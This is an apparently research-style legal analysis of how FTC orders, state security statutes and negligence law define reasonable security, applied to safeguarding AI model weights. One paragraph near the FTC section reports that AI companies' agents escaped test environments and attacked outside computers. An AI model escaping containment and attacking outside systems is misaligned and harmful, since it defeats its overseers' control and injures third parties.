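The FTC's complaints allege many of the same failures. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit found that every allegation in the FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, had a close counterpart in the complaint against Wyndham. The FTC alleged that both companies stored data in a vulnerable form, neglected known methods of attack, allowed weak passwords, failed to separate their computers from the internet, and did too little to detect intruders. The LabMD complaint repeated several of these allegations and added newer ones, such as failing to require two-factor login and using operating systems that the manufacturer no longer updated.

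The FTC nearly always alleges that a company's security failures were unreasonable "taken together". Someone reading a complaint that lists seven failures can't tell whether a company with four of them would also have broken the law. Wyndham raised this point, and the court answered that complaints can still help companies see that they might be liable. They can, but they help a company recognise bad security much more than they help it know when it has done enough.

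Settlements rarely establish what counts as reasonable security, because the company usually admits nothing and promises to run a security program. The FTC's guidance then restates what the agency alleged. A 2007 guidebook recommended encryption, firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to breaches, but did not state that Section 5 required any of them. *Start with Security*, which the FTC published in 2015, drew ten lessons from more than 50 settlements, such as limiting access to data, dividing up networks and checking service providers' security. A company that ignored these lessons would find it harder to claim that a later complaint was a surprise.

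Privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these settlements work much like common law, which judges build up by deciding cases. Lawyers study the settlements to predict what the FTC will do and advise clients accordingly, and the agency has been fairly consistent. Lawyers' publications support this description. In *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015), for example, the law firm Orrick told companies to adapt their security to the consent decrees and guidelines that "outline the contours of reasonableness".

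But settlements are not precedents. No judge has tested the FTC's reasoning in them, and a company may settle even when the FTC's case is weak, because fighting it would cost more. The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use" for understanding what Section 5 specifically requires, and found the complaints more informative. It also doubted whether it was fair to expect companies in 2008 to have read either. When the judges asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult these documents for guidance, its lawyer could not give an example.

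Solove and Hartzog are probably right about how lawyers use the settlements, but comparing the settlements to common law makes the rules drawn from them look more firmly established than they are. LabMD is one of the few companies to have fought the FTC through a full hearing, and the first judge to hear the evidence ruled against the agency. Judges might have done the same in cases that settled.

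### Orders before and after LabMD

The decision also put most of the FTC's existing data-security orders in doubt because their wording was similar to the LabMD order's, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). The FTC responded by writing more specific orders.

A proposed order from December 2025 shows the change. It concerns Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad and ran a "bridge" for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, alleges that Nomad released inadequately tested code in June 2022 that let users withdraw assets without authorisation. Hackers found the flaw on 1 August, and hundreds of people copied the method. Within hours they had taken about $186 million, nearly everything in the bridge. Nomad first heard about it from a social media user. It had no switch for stopping the bridge,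 although its marketing had called it absurd to let $100 million leave in one transaction without one. An engineer on a plane had to send fragments of code to a colleague by chat, and the bridge was empty before they could shut it down. Users lost more than $100 million.

The table compares LabMD's order with the one in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* for Nomad.

| Term | LabMD (2016) | Nomad (proposed 2025) |
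|---|---|---|
| Main duty | A program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information | A program "designed" to protect consumers' financial assets from theft |
| Choice of safeguards | Appropriate to the company's size, complexity and activities, and the sensitivity of the data | Based on the volume of assets at risk and the likelihood of loss |
| Named safeguards | None beyond "reasonable safeguards" for identified risks | Secure development and testing, yearly staff training, monitoring for unusual activity, and a way to pause irrevocable transactions |
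| Exceptions | None | No pause mechanism if an executive swears that it is technically infeasible and explains why |
| Risk assessment and testing | Required, with "regular" testing or monitoring | Each at least once every 12 months |
| Responsibility | A designated employee | A designated employee, yearly reports to the board, and yearly certification by the chief executive |
| Outside assessor | A qualified professional certifies that the program gives "reasonable assurance" | The FTC approves the assessor, who must identify weaknesses, cite evidence and not rely mainly on management's word |
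| Duration | At least 20 years | 10 years, with exceptions |

The pause mechanism would pass Judge Tjoflat's test, because if Nomad had neither built one nor filed the sworn statement, the FTC could prove it without experts. The requirement for "secure software development and testing practices" is less certain to pass, because two experts could disagree about whether a particular kind of test was necessary. Some parts of the new order are therefore still reasonableness standards, even without the word "reasonable". The comparison between the two cases is imperfect, since LabMD held medical data and Nomad held money, and Nomad gave up its right to challenge the order in court.

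Between the LabMD and Nomad orders, the requirements for the assessor changed at least as much as the safeguards. LabMD's assessor would have had to certify that the program was working well enough, which encourages a short letter of approval. Nomad's assessor would have to explain the evidence for each finding and record the hours each team member worked. The FTC took comments on the proposed Nomad order until 20 January 2026, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025).

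Two other recent cases follow the same pattern. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against GoDaddy, a large web-hosting company, after alleging that it had failed to keep track of its computers and software, monitor security events properly, or separate its shared hosting from less secure systems. In Illuminate Education's case, the FTC alleged that a hacker reached the data of about 10 million students by using the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*, Illuminate must, among other things, delete personal information it does not need, publish limits on how long it keeps the rest, and have its security chief certify compliance every year. The order received final approval on 5 June 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *When 'We Take Security Seriously' Isn't Enough*.

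### The Safeguards Rule

The FTC has gone further for some financial firms and written a list of controls that applies to all of them. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required it to set security standards for the financial institutions it oversees, which include mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. Its first Safeguards Rule, a short one issued in 2002, required each firm to have a written security program with safeguards appropriate to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its customers' data. The firm had to put someone in charge, assess its risks, design and test safeguards, oversee its service providers, and update the program. The five items in the LabMD order closely follow this rule, so the FTC used much the same text for a general regulation and for an order to a single company.

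In 2021 the FTC kept that structure and added specific requirements. Among other things, a firm must now:

- limit each user's access to the customer information that the user needs
- encrypt customer information in storage and when sending it over external networks
- require multi-factor login for anyone who accesses its information systems
- log what authorised users do and watch for unauthorised access
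- dispose of customer information within two years of last using it, unless it has a legitimate reason to keep it
- either monitor its systems continuously, or test them with a simulated attack every year and scan them for vulnerabilities every six months
- write an incident response plan and report on its security to its board at least once a year

The rule allows compensating controls, which are measures a firm may use in place of a listed one if they protect as well. If encryption is infeasible, the firm may use "effective alternative compensating controls" that the person in charge of its security has reviewed and approved. For multi-factor login, that person may approve "reasonably equivalent or more secure" access controls in writing, and the firm need not show that multi-factor login is infeasible. The firm makes both decisions itself, so the FTC can challenge a poor one only afterwards.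 Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from several duties, including the response plan and the report to the board.

The commissioners adopted the amendments by three votes to two. The dissenters, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, preferred the flexibility of the old rule. They argued that the FTC lacked evidence that the new requirements would reduce harm enough to justify their cost, especially for smaller firms. They also thought firms would spend limited money on complying with the new requirements rather than on addressing their own main risks, and they objected to the FTC involving itself in how boards supervise security.

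Their point about costs is hard to dismiss, because a small tax preparer and a large lender face many of the same requirements. The charge of rigidity is weaker for login and encryption, where the rule allows alternatives. By 2021 the FTC could draw on detailed security rules that New York's financial regulator issued in 2017. In Kaplow's terms, this reduced the cost of writing the rule, and thousands of firms stood to benefit from knowing what it required.

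The reasoning in *Wyndham* suggests another drawback of detailed regulations. The Third Circuit observed that courts seem to require clearer notice from regulations than from statutes. An agency that defines "reasonable" security for model weights by regulation might therefore have to write more precisely than the legislature did.

### Stolen weights and injury to consumers

The Safeguards Rule protects customer information, so it would not cover weights. Section 5 is more flexible, but the FTC's cases nearly all involve something that belonged to consumers or described them, such as card numbers, medical records or cryptocurrency. Weights belong to the developer, and its customers may not lose anything if someone steals them.

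The Nomad case comes closest to a theft of model weights. It did not depend on personal data, the theft was fast and largely irreversible, and the FTC treated the lack of an emergency stop as part of the violation. But the thieves took the users' own money, so the injury was obvious. After a theft of weights, the FTC would have to show that somebody had used the model to hurt consumers, or was likely to.

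Some parts of this argument would be fairly easy to make. The victims need not be the developer's customers, since LabMD's clients were doctors and Illuminate's were schools. A patient whose hospital is attacked with a stolen model could not reasonably have avoided the harm. A criminal's involvement also does not protect a company with poor security, because the court in *Wyndham* rejected the idea that a business cannot be unfair when it is the victim of a crime.

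Likelihood of injury is harder to prove. If criminals emptied people's bank accounts with a stolen model, the FTC could point to an actual injury, although it would still have to prove that they used that model and not a freely available one. Before any such harm, it would have to argue that poor security made injury "likely". In LabMD's case, the commissioners reasoned that even a small chance of injury can be enough if the potential injury is large, which would suit a case about a frontier model. When the Eleventh Circuit suspended the order in 2016, it doubted that "likely" could cover something with a low likelihood. That view was only preliminary, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

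The law also counts only harm to consumers. In the earlier example, a $5 million security measure spares outsiders an expected $18 million of harm. If all of that harm would fall on consumers, omitting the measure looks unfair. But if only $4 million would fall on consumers and the rest would be damage to national security, the measure costs more than it saves consumers, and the developer could argue that the benefit of lower costs outweighs the injury. The FTC would therefore have a much stronger case if stolen weights led to ordinary fraud than if they helped a foreign army.

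If the FTC charged a developer with deception, it would not need to prove substantial injury, but it would need to show that the developer made a false or misleading claim that mattered to consumers. Nomad's promises clearly mattered, since its users were trusting it with their money. Someone choosing a chatbot may not care how well the developer guards its weights, although a business that builds its products on the model might.

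Even a successful case would probably not lead to a fine for the theft itself, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice under Section 5. It can obtain an order, and each violation of that order can bring a penalty of up to $51,744, according to the FTC's announcement of the Nomad settlement. The FTC could also write a general rule defining poor weight security as an unfair practice, with penalties for knowing violations, but it would first need reason to believe that the practice was widespread. That might be difficult to show with only a few frontier developers.

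The FTC may soon have to decide how far consumer injury extends in AI cases. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026) and follows incidents in which the companies' AI agents escaped test environments and attacked outside computers. The agency has since demanded documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations. These incidents did not involve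 stolen weights. But if the FTC treats harm to outsiders from an escaped agent as consumer injury, it could make much the same argument about harm from a stolen model.

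## How do state data-protection statutes define reasonable security?

The FTC had to derive a security duty from the word "unfair", but about half of the states have passed statutes that expressly require reasonable security for personal information. State laws vary considerably in how much detail they add to that requirement. California's statute adds almost nothing, while New York's rules for banks and insurers require multi-factor login for everyone who uses those companies' systems. Legislators did not write any of these laws with model weights in mind, but the laws show how states have treated the word "reasonable", which SB 1047 would also have used.

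### California's bare duty

California Civil Code *Section 1798.81.5* (2023) requires a business that holds personal information about Californians to have "reasonable security procedures and practices" that suit the nature of the information. It names no other factors, such as the size of the business, the cost of protection or the strength of the likely attacker, so a court would have to consider those under the word "reasonable".

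California's definition of personal information works slightly like a list of controls because it rewards encryption, though it doesn't require it. A name stored with a Social Security number counts as personal information only if at least one of the two is unencrypted and unredacted, so the statute doesn't cover the record if a business encrypts both. The section also treats a business as compliant if it obeys another state or federal law that protects the information better. If that law lists required controls, the list determines what California requires of the business.

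The wording has mattered more since 2020, when the California Consumer Privacy Act let people sue after some breaches. Constangy's *What are "Reasonable Security Procedures" under the CA Consumer Privacy Act?* explains that they can sue when someone steals their unencrypted information because a business violated the duty of reasonable security. The Act originally set damages at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, without proof of loss. A theft of 100,000 people's records could cost a business between $10 million and $75 million, and whether the business is liable depends largely on what a court thinks "reasonable" means.

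A 2019 California bill would have defined reasonable security to include a program that reasonably conforms to specified NIST standards. The 2023 text of the Civil Code section still has no such definition.

### The attorney general's twenty controls

The closest thing California had to a definition of reasonable security came from Kamala Harris, then its attorney general. The California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016) analysed 657 breaches that organisations reported to the state over four years, affecting more than 49 million records. It recommended the Critical Security Controls, a list of 20 measures maintained by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit. Federal agencies developed the first version of the list in 2008, and CIS updates it using lessons from real attacks.

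The CIS Controls begin with an inventory of devices, because a company cannot protect a device it doesn't know it has. Later controls include limiting administrators' privileges, fixing known flaws, analysing logs and training staff. Each control has more detailed sub-controls, and an organisation can choose the ones that suit its size and data. A small business might list its computers by hand, while a large one would use software to find every device on its network.

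Harris's report described the 20 controls as a minimum and said that an organisation's failure to implement all those that apply to its environment "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, called this a striking effort to "regulate-by-report". Another law firm, Hanson Bridgett (2016), inferred that the attorney general would use the controls as enforcement guidelines when no statute, case or regulation gave a definite answer.

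The report had no binding legal force, so a judge could ignore it. Its opening page warns readers not to treat it as legal advice or state policy, and California agencies generally cannot enforce a general rule that they have not adopted through formal rulemaking. The report probably still influenced companies, since it showed them the views of the office that might sue them, and a plaintiff's expert could cite it. A company could still dispute which controls applied to its environment. CIS also reorganised the list into 18 controls in 2021, so a company using the current edition no longer follows the 20 controls that the report described.

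The breaches support setting a minimum standard. In nearly all cases where attackers exploited a known software flaw, a fix had been available for more than a year, which is good evidence that many organisations neglected basic measures. It is weaker evidence of how much protection the full list gives, because the report did not compare breached organisations with similar ones that had implemented the list, and it acknowledged that the controls would not stop every attack. The thieves who took card numbers from shops were also mostly a different kind of attacker from a state intelligence service that wants a frontier model.

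### New York's examples

New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 begins with a similar duty. Its main security section, the New York General Business Law's *Data security protections*, requires "reasonable safeguards to protect the security, confidentiality and integrity of the private information". It then gives 14 examples under three headings:

- **Administrative:** putting someone in charge, identifying foreseeable risks, checking whether existing safeguards control them, training employees, choosing capable service providers, and adjusting the program as the business changes.
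- **Technical:** assessing risks in the design of networks and software and in how data is processed, sent and stored, responding to attacks, and regularly testing key controls.
- **Physical:** assessing risks of storage and disposal, detecting intrusions, preventing unauthorised access, and erasing information within a reasonable time after the business stops needing it.

SB 1047 used the same three headings for AI developers but listed no examples under them. With New York's examples added, a developer would have known that it needed a named person in charge of security and regular tests, but it would have learned little about logins. Most of the examples are management tasks, and they don't include encryption or multi-factor login. A developer could match the example about assessing risk by assessing its network and deciding that passwords were enough, although a court might still find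 that decision unreasonable.

The Act deems a business compliant if its program has "reasonable" safeguards "such as the following", and it lists 14 examples. A business that relies on this provision must therefore still show that its safeguards were reasonable, and it cannot be sure whether it needs all 14 examples or most of them.

New York also deems a business compliant if it is subject to, and complies with, certain other security rules, including the federal rules for financial institutions and patient records. A bank or hospital can qualify this way, but a software company that voluntarily copies a bank's security program cannot, because the bank's rules do not apply to it.

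Small businesses need only safeguards appropriate to their size, activities and data. A business counts as small if it meets any one of three tests, such as having fewer than 50 employees, so an AI company with 40 employees and billions of dollars would qualify. If lawmakers used this definition in a law on weight security, they could relax the duty for a company whose model would be extremely dangerous if stolen or leaked.

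Only New York's attorney general can enforce the SHIELD Act's security duty. The Act does not give individuals the right to sue that Californians have, so private lawsuits under it will not help define "reasonable".

### Massachusetts and technical feasibility

Massachusetts has had a list of required controls since 2010. The state's Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation issued the regulation, 201 CMR 17.00, under the title *Standards for the Protection of Personal Information of Residents of the Commonwealth*. *Written Information Security Programs*, a practice note by the lawyer Krasnow (2022), describes the regulation's requirements as among the most stringent and detailed of any state's. Everyone who holds personal information about a resident must have a written security program, with safeguards appropriate to the size and type of the business, its resources, the amount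 of data it stores and the need for confidentiality.

For computers, the program must include certain elements "at a minimum, and to the extent technically feasible". Among other things, a business must:

- block access after repeated failed logins
- give each user a unique identity and a password that is not the manufacturer's default
- limit access to people who need the information for their jobs
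- encrypt personal information on laptops and portable devices, and when sending it wirelessly or over public networks
- keep firewalls, security patches and malware protection reasonably up to date

An inspector can check some of these requirements without much judgement. For instance, the regulator's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding 201 CMR 17.00* explains that a password on a laptop does not count as encryption, because the data stays readable. But the same document defines "technically feasible" to mean that if there is a reasonable technological means of achieving a required result, the business must use it. The regulator also reads the computer requirements in light of each business's size and risks, and judges compliance case by case.

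This was a deliberate change from the stricter February 2009 version of the regulation. The revision that August moved several requirements into non-binding guidance, applied the feasibility exception to all the computer requirements and made the encryption clause technology-neutral. The office described the risk-based approach as especially important for small businesses that hold little personal information.

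The feasibility clause has kept up with technology better than some of the specific items. The guidance, which mentions BlackBerries and netbooks, states that there was little generally accepted encryption for mobile phones. Phones now commonly encrypt their storage by default, so the clause requires more than it did in 2010, without amendment. By contrast, the login clause requires a reasonably secure way of assigning passwords, or another technology such as biometrics or tokens, so a business that uses only good passwords can still satisfy it. A prosecutor who wanted to challenge password-only access to very sensitive data would have to rely on the general duty to have appropriate safeguards.

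The phrase "technically feasible" can automatically extend the duty to better tools as they become available, but only for results the drafters included.

Compliance with the federal patient-records rules does not excuse a hospital from the Massachusetts regulation, as it would from the SHIELD Act's general duty.

### New York's rules for financial firms

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which will also house the state's new AI office, has the most demanding list of the four. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, applies to the banks, insurers and other financial companies that DFS supervises. The FTC drew on the regulation for the Safeguards Rule.

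The department amended the regulation on 1 November 2023. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023), these were the most significant changes since 2017, and the department attributed them to more sophisticated attackers, easier attacks, and better controls available at a reasonable cost. The department's slides, in Privacy Security Academy's *NY DFS Amended Cybersecurity Regulation Overview* (2024), say that most incidents involve criminals using the same well-known techniques. They also claim that organisations can protect themselves against more than 90 percent of the threats they face daily. If most attacks are alike, Kaplow's argument favours deciding once which controls are required and writing them into the regulation.

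For example, in 2017 the regulation required multi-factor login mainly for people connecting from outside a firm's network. The amended section, *Multi-Factor Authentication* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires it "for any individual accessing any information systems" of the firm. Some smaller firms need it only for remote access, for outside applications that hold nonpublic information, and for most accounts with special privileges. The department gave firms two years to prepare, so the requirement took effect on 1 November 2025.

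A firm can use a "reasonably equivalent or more secure" compensating control if its chief information security officer approves it in writing and reviews it at least once a year. A firm without such an officer cannot approve a substitute. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025) reports the department's reasoning that firms with fairly common systems should be able to use multi-factor login everywhere, while those with complicated systems would benefit from having an officer anyway.

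The department had to explain even this rule in further guidance in February 2026, which Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance* (2026) summarises. The user must present two different types of proof, such as something known and something held, so two passwords do not count. A prompt on a phone can count, but attackers sometimes send prompts until a tired user approves one, so the department recommends measures such as making the user match a number. It also expects the firm's officer to be able to justify any compensating control used as a substitute. Such a control may be reasonable while the firm is combining its systems with those of a company it has just bought, but unreasonable a year later.

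The insurance law blog InsureReinsure notes that the department does not require a particular product. The definition also does not require the hardware keys that the developer in the invented theft lacked. But if that developer were a covered firm and its contractor logged in with only a password, the firm would have violated the rule from 1 November 2025, unless a security officer had approved a substitute. The department could have acted on that violation before any intruder arrived. Under California's duty or the SHIELD Act's, the parties would first have to argue about whether a password was reasonable.

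The amendments also set stricter requirements for the largest firms, called Class A companies. According to Mondaq's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations*, these firms need independent audits, special management and monitoring of privileged accounts, automatic blocking of common passwords, software that monitors individual machines for unusual activity, and centralised logs. A security officer can approve, in writing, substitutes for several of these. A weights law could divide developers in a similar way, although the model's danger might be a better criterion than the company's size.

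### A list for auditors

Regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency that took effect in January 2026 require certain businesses to have annual cybersecurity audits. The audit requirement applies to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, and to businesses above a revenue threshold that handle the information of at least 250,000 people or households, or sensitive information about at least 50,000 people. The largest must complete their first audit reports by April 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030.

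The auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the security program under review. The audit must assess how the program protects personal information and examine whichever of 18 components apply to the business. The components include multi-factor login, encryption, access controls, an inventory of systems, vulnerability scans, logging, network monitoring, secure coding, oversight of service providers and incident response plans. The audit report must identify gaps and explain how the business will address them. An executive must certify to the agency each year that the audit is complete.

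The regulations require an auditor to assess the components on this list, such as multi-factor login, where they are applicable, but do not separately require every covered business to adopt them. Businesses still face considerable practical pressure to do so. Once an auditor has recorded a business's lack of multi-factor login as a weakness, the business will have difficulty persuading a court after a breach that it was reasonable to overlook the problem.

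An AI developer can narrow its Illinois audit by committing to less in its framework, but a Californian business cannot shorten the list of subjects that the state's privacy agency sets for its auditor. A similar list for model weights might be a useful compromise while lawmakers are unsure which measures to require, since developers would at least have to explain in writing why they had left something out.

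### Safe harbours

Several states have tried to make reasonable security more predictable by rewarding companies that follow recognised standards. Ohio was the first, in 2018. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business with a qualifying program an affirmative defence, which it must raise and prove, against claims in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) that its lack of reasonable security caused a breach. Utah and Connecticut followed in 2021, and Texas in 2025 with the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program*.

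| State | Protection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Complete defence to tort claims that poor security caused a breach | Does not cover other kinds of claim, such as breach of contract |
| Utah | Defence to claims over poor security, and in some cases over the response to a breach and notice of it | Unavailable if the business knew of the threat and did not act within a reasonable time |
| Connecticut | No punitive damages in tort | Unavailable for gross negligence or for wilful or wanton conduct |
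| Texas | No exemplary damages, meaning sums awarded as punishment | Only for businesses with fewer than 250 employees |

Suppose a jury would otherwise award the victims of a breach $2 million in compensation and $3 million in exemplary damages for negligence. A business that proved the defence would owe nothing on that claim in Ohio but would still owe the $2 million in Texas.

The qualifying standards overlap heavily and include the CIS Controls, several NIST publications and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. A business covered by the federal rules for patient records or financial institutions can qualify by conforming to those rules. *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, a Cleveland State University analysis of the Ohio act, notes that a business relying on the payment card industry's standard must also conform to one of the general frameworks. When a standard changes, Ohio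 gives a business a year to conform to the new version. Following revised standards helps the law stay current with technology without new legislation, but it also lets private bodies such as CIS change what businesses must do to keep their defence.

Texas divides businesses by size. Those with fewer than 20 employees need only simplified measures, including password policies and suitable training. Those with 20 to 99 need moderate measures, including the first tier of the CIS Controls, and those with 100 to 249 need to conform to a recognised framework. The list of frameworks includes SOC 2, in which an auditor tests controls that a company has largely designed itself to meet general criteria. The list ends with "other similar frameworks or standards of the cybersecurity industry", so parties could dispute which other frameworks qualify.

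Under a safe harbour like Ohio's, the parties may argue about whether a company's security program "reasonably conforms" to a framework, instead of arguing directly about whether its security was reasonable. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warned that conformity could be hard to prove, because many of the frameworks, like NIST's, have no standard certification process. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework mostly describes results, such as protecting stored data, and lets an organisation choose how to achieve them. Two experts could disagree about whether a company had conformed to it, much as they could about the order against LabMD, but their argument would be narrower because both must start from the same document. Ohio's law also requires the court to consider the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of tools and the resources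 available, which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

No court appears to have decided a published case on the basis of any of these four safe harbours. Most lawsuits over breaches settle, or end on other grounds, before a court examines a company's security in detail. There is therefore little evidence that the safe harbours work as intended in court. Companies may still value them as a reason to adopt a standard, or as a point to raise in settlement talks.

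### What attorneys general have charged

Like the FTC, state attorneys general have spelled out what the state laws require mostly by settling with companies after breaches. Three recent cases suggest what the attorneys general look for.

In November 2024 New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services settled with two car insurers for $11.3 million. GEICO paid $9.75 million after attackers used its online quoting tools to obtain the driving licence numbers of about 116,000 New Yorkers. The state said that GEICO had failed to search its systems thoroughly for similar weaknesses after earlier attacks. Travelers paid $1.55 million after intruders used stolen passwords to enter its agent portal, which lacked multi-factor authentication. Travelers did not notice the intrusion for more than seven months.

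In October 2024, Marriott agreed to pay $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia over a breach of the guest database of Starwood, a hotel group it bought in 2016. Intruders had access to the database from 2014 until 2018, and the breach affected 131.5 million guest records in the United States. The attorneys general alleged that Marriott had failed to maintain reasonable security and to fix weaknesses in the systems it took over.

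In November 2025, California, Connecticut and New York obtained $5.1 million from Illuminate Education over the same breach for which the FTC imposed an order without a fine. The states complained about the former employee's login, and also that Illuminate had not properly monitored suspicious activity or kept its backup databases separate from its live ones.

Two failures recur in these cases: weak login controls, such as a missing second factor or an account that should have been disabled, and slow detection. An attorney general would recognise both in the hypothetical theft of model weights, where the contractor had no hardware key and the developer took nine days to notice the copying. Nine days is much better than seven months by the standards of these cases, but it may not help if the whole file was taken on the first day.

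These settlement payments are a poor guide to what bad security costs. Marriott paid about 40 cents for each American guest record, while GEICO paid about $84 for each affected New Yorker. The cases involved different states, laws and kinds of information, and a settlement depends on how strong each side thinks its case is as well as on how bad the security was. A theft of model weights would be even harder to price per person, because the stolen file would not contain a list of the people it might harm.

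## How do courts decide whether security was reasonable?

A settlement shows what a regulator considers unreasonable, but judges don't have to agree with it. They have a much older approach to deciding whether someone took reasonable care, which comes mostly from negligence lawsuits. A court applying a "reasonable" security duty to model weights would probably start with that approach.

### The burden of a precaution

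Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their loss. The best-known test for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge.

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was tied up at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug carelessly adjusted its mooring lines while preparing to move another barge, and all six barges drifted away. A tanker's propeller made a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

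Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the injury if it did (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

*B* < *PL*.

Hand did not put numbers into the formula. He ruled narrowly that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless there was an excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

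Few precautions remove a risk completely, so a more exact version of the test compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. The $5 million security measure in the earlier example would save outsiders an expected $18 million, so a developer that omitted it would be negligent by this test. If the outsiders could sue successfully, the developer would have to count their losses as its own.

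### When a whole industry is careless

The formula doesn't account for what other companies do. Judge Hand had already considered, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), whether a defendant could escape liability by showing that it followed its industry's customs.

In March 1928 two tugs left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. A gale off New Jersey sank the last barge in each tow. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter after the morning forecast, which was milder than the evening one. The two tugs received neither forecast because the only radios aboard were the captains' own sets, which did not work. Both captains testified that they would have turned back if they had heard the evening forecast.

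In *The T.J. Hooper*, only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had followed industry practice. Judge Learned Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. An adequate radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it warned captains of dangers they could not learn about otherwise.

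Hand's remark went further than his case required. He noted that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. A court can more easily fault a company for lacking something that a competitor has than for lacking something that nobody has. In the barge case, Hand left open whether custom should decide if an attendant must stay aboard at night. Custom is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of what is reasonable.

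### Why data-breach suits rarely reach the question

Most lawsuits over data breaches end before a judge examines the company's security. Some fail for lack of standing, because a federal court will hear a claim only from someone with a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm does not by itself support a claim for damages. Federal courts have disagreed about how far this ruling excludes people whose data has been stolen but not yet used.

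Other lawsuits fail because the court finds that the company owed the victims no duty of care. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania addressed this problem in *Dittman v. UPMC* (Baer, 2018). Thieves had stolen the names, Social Security numbers and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used some of the data to file false tax returns. The employees sued in 2014, alleging that UPMC had failed to encrypt the data properly, set up adequate firewalls or properly check users' identities.

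The trial judge dismissed the negligence claim without examining UPMC's security. He thought a new duty might produce "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits". He also thought there were no generally accepted standards of care for protecting data, and doubted that juries and expert witnesses could develop any. An appeal court upheld the dismissal two to one, adding that UPMC should not have to spend heavily on security when nothing could prevent breaches altogether.

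The state's Supreme Court disagreed with both courts. Baer reasoned that the case required no new duty, because anyone whose actions create a risk must already use reasonable care to protect others from it. UPMC had created such a risk by requiring its employees to hand over their data and then storing it on internet-connected computers. The thieves' crime did not excuse UPMC, because a company that leaves such data poorly protected should realise that somebody may steal it.

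UPMC also relied on the economic loss rule, which in its broad form bars negligence claims over purely financial harm. Under that form, someone who lost $5,000 to identity fraud could not recover it through a negligence claim, even though they could recover the same amount from a careless driver who wrecked their car. Baer held that Pennsylvania's rule does not bar a claim if the defendant broke a duty independent of any contract. Business groups supporting UPMC told the court that most states apply the rule more broadly.

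The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) described the decision as the first in which a state supreme court formally recognised such a duty. Appeal courts in other states had reached the opposite conclusion, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2019), a pro-business legal group, suggested that Pennsylvania might become an outlier. In one of those earlier cases, an Illinois court refused to create a duty after Chicago's public schools mailed out personal information about more than 1,700 former employees. The court would not go beyond what the legislature had required, which was only that victims be told of a disclosure.

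More than four years after the employees sued, the courts had decided only that their claim could go ahead. Many companies settle at about this point, before they have to hand over internal documents about their security.

People harmed with a stolen AI model would face the same obstacles and some extra ones. UPMC's employees had a relationship with UPMC, but a hospital that criminals attack with a stolen model may never have dealt with the developer. Baer's reasoning about creating a risk could still help the hospital, since the developer chose to train a dangerous model and keep it on a network. Baer also cited a legal treatise that says a property holder may have to guard against crime if the property offers a "peculiar temptation" to harmful interference, which describes model weights fairly well. But the decision covers only employers and their employees' data, so a court would have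 to extend it a long way to cover the hospital.

### Two bank robberies

Courts have ruled on security more directly in cases where thieves stole money from a company's bank account. These cases fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial payments that the states have adopted. The bank ordinarily bears the loss from a payment its customer did not authorise. It can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

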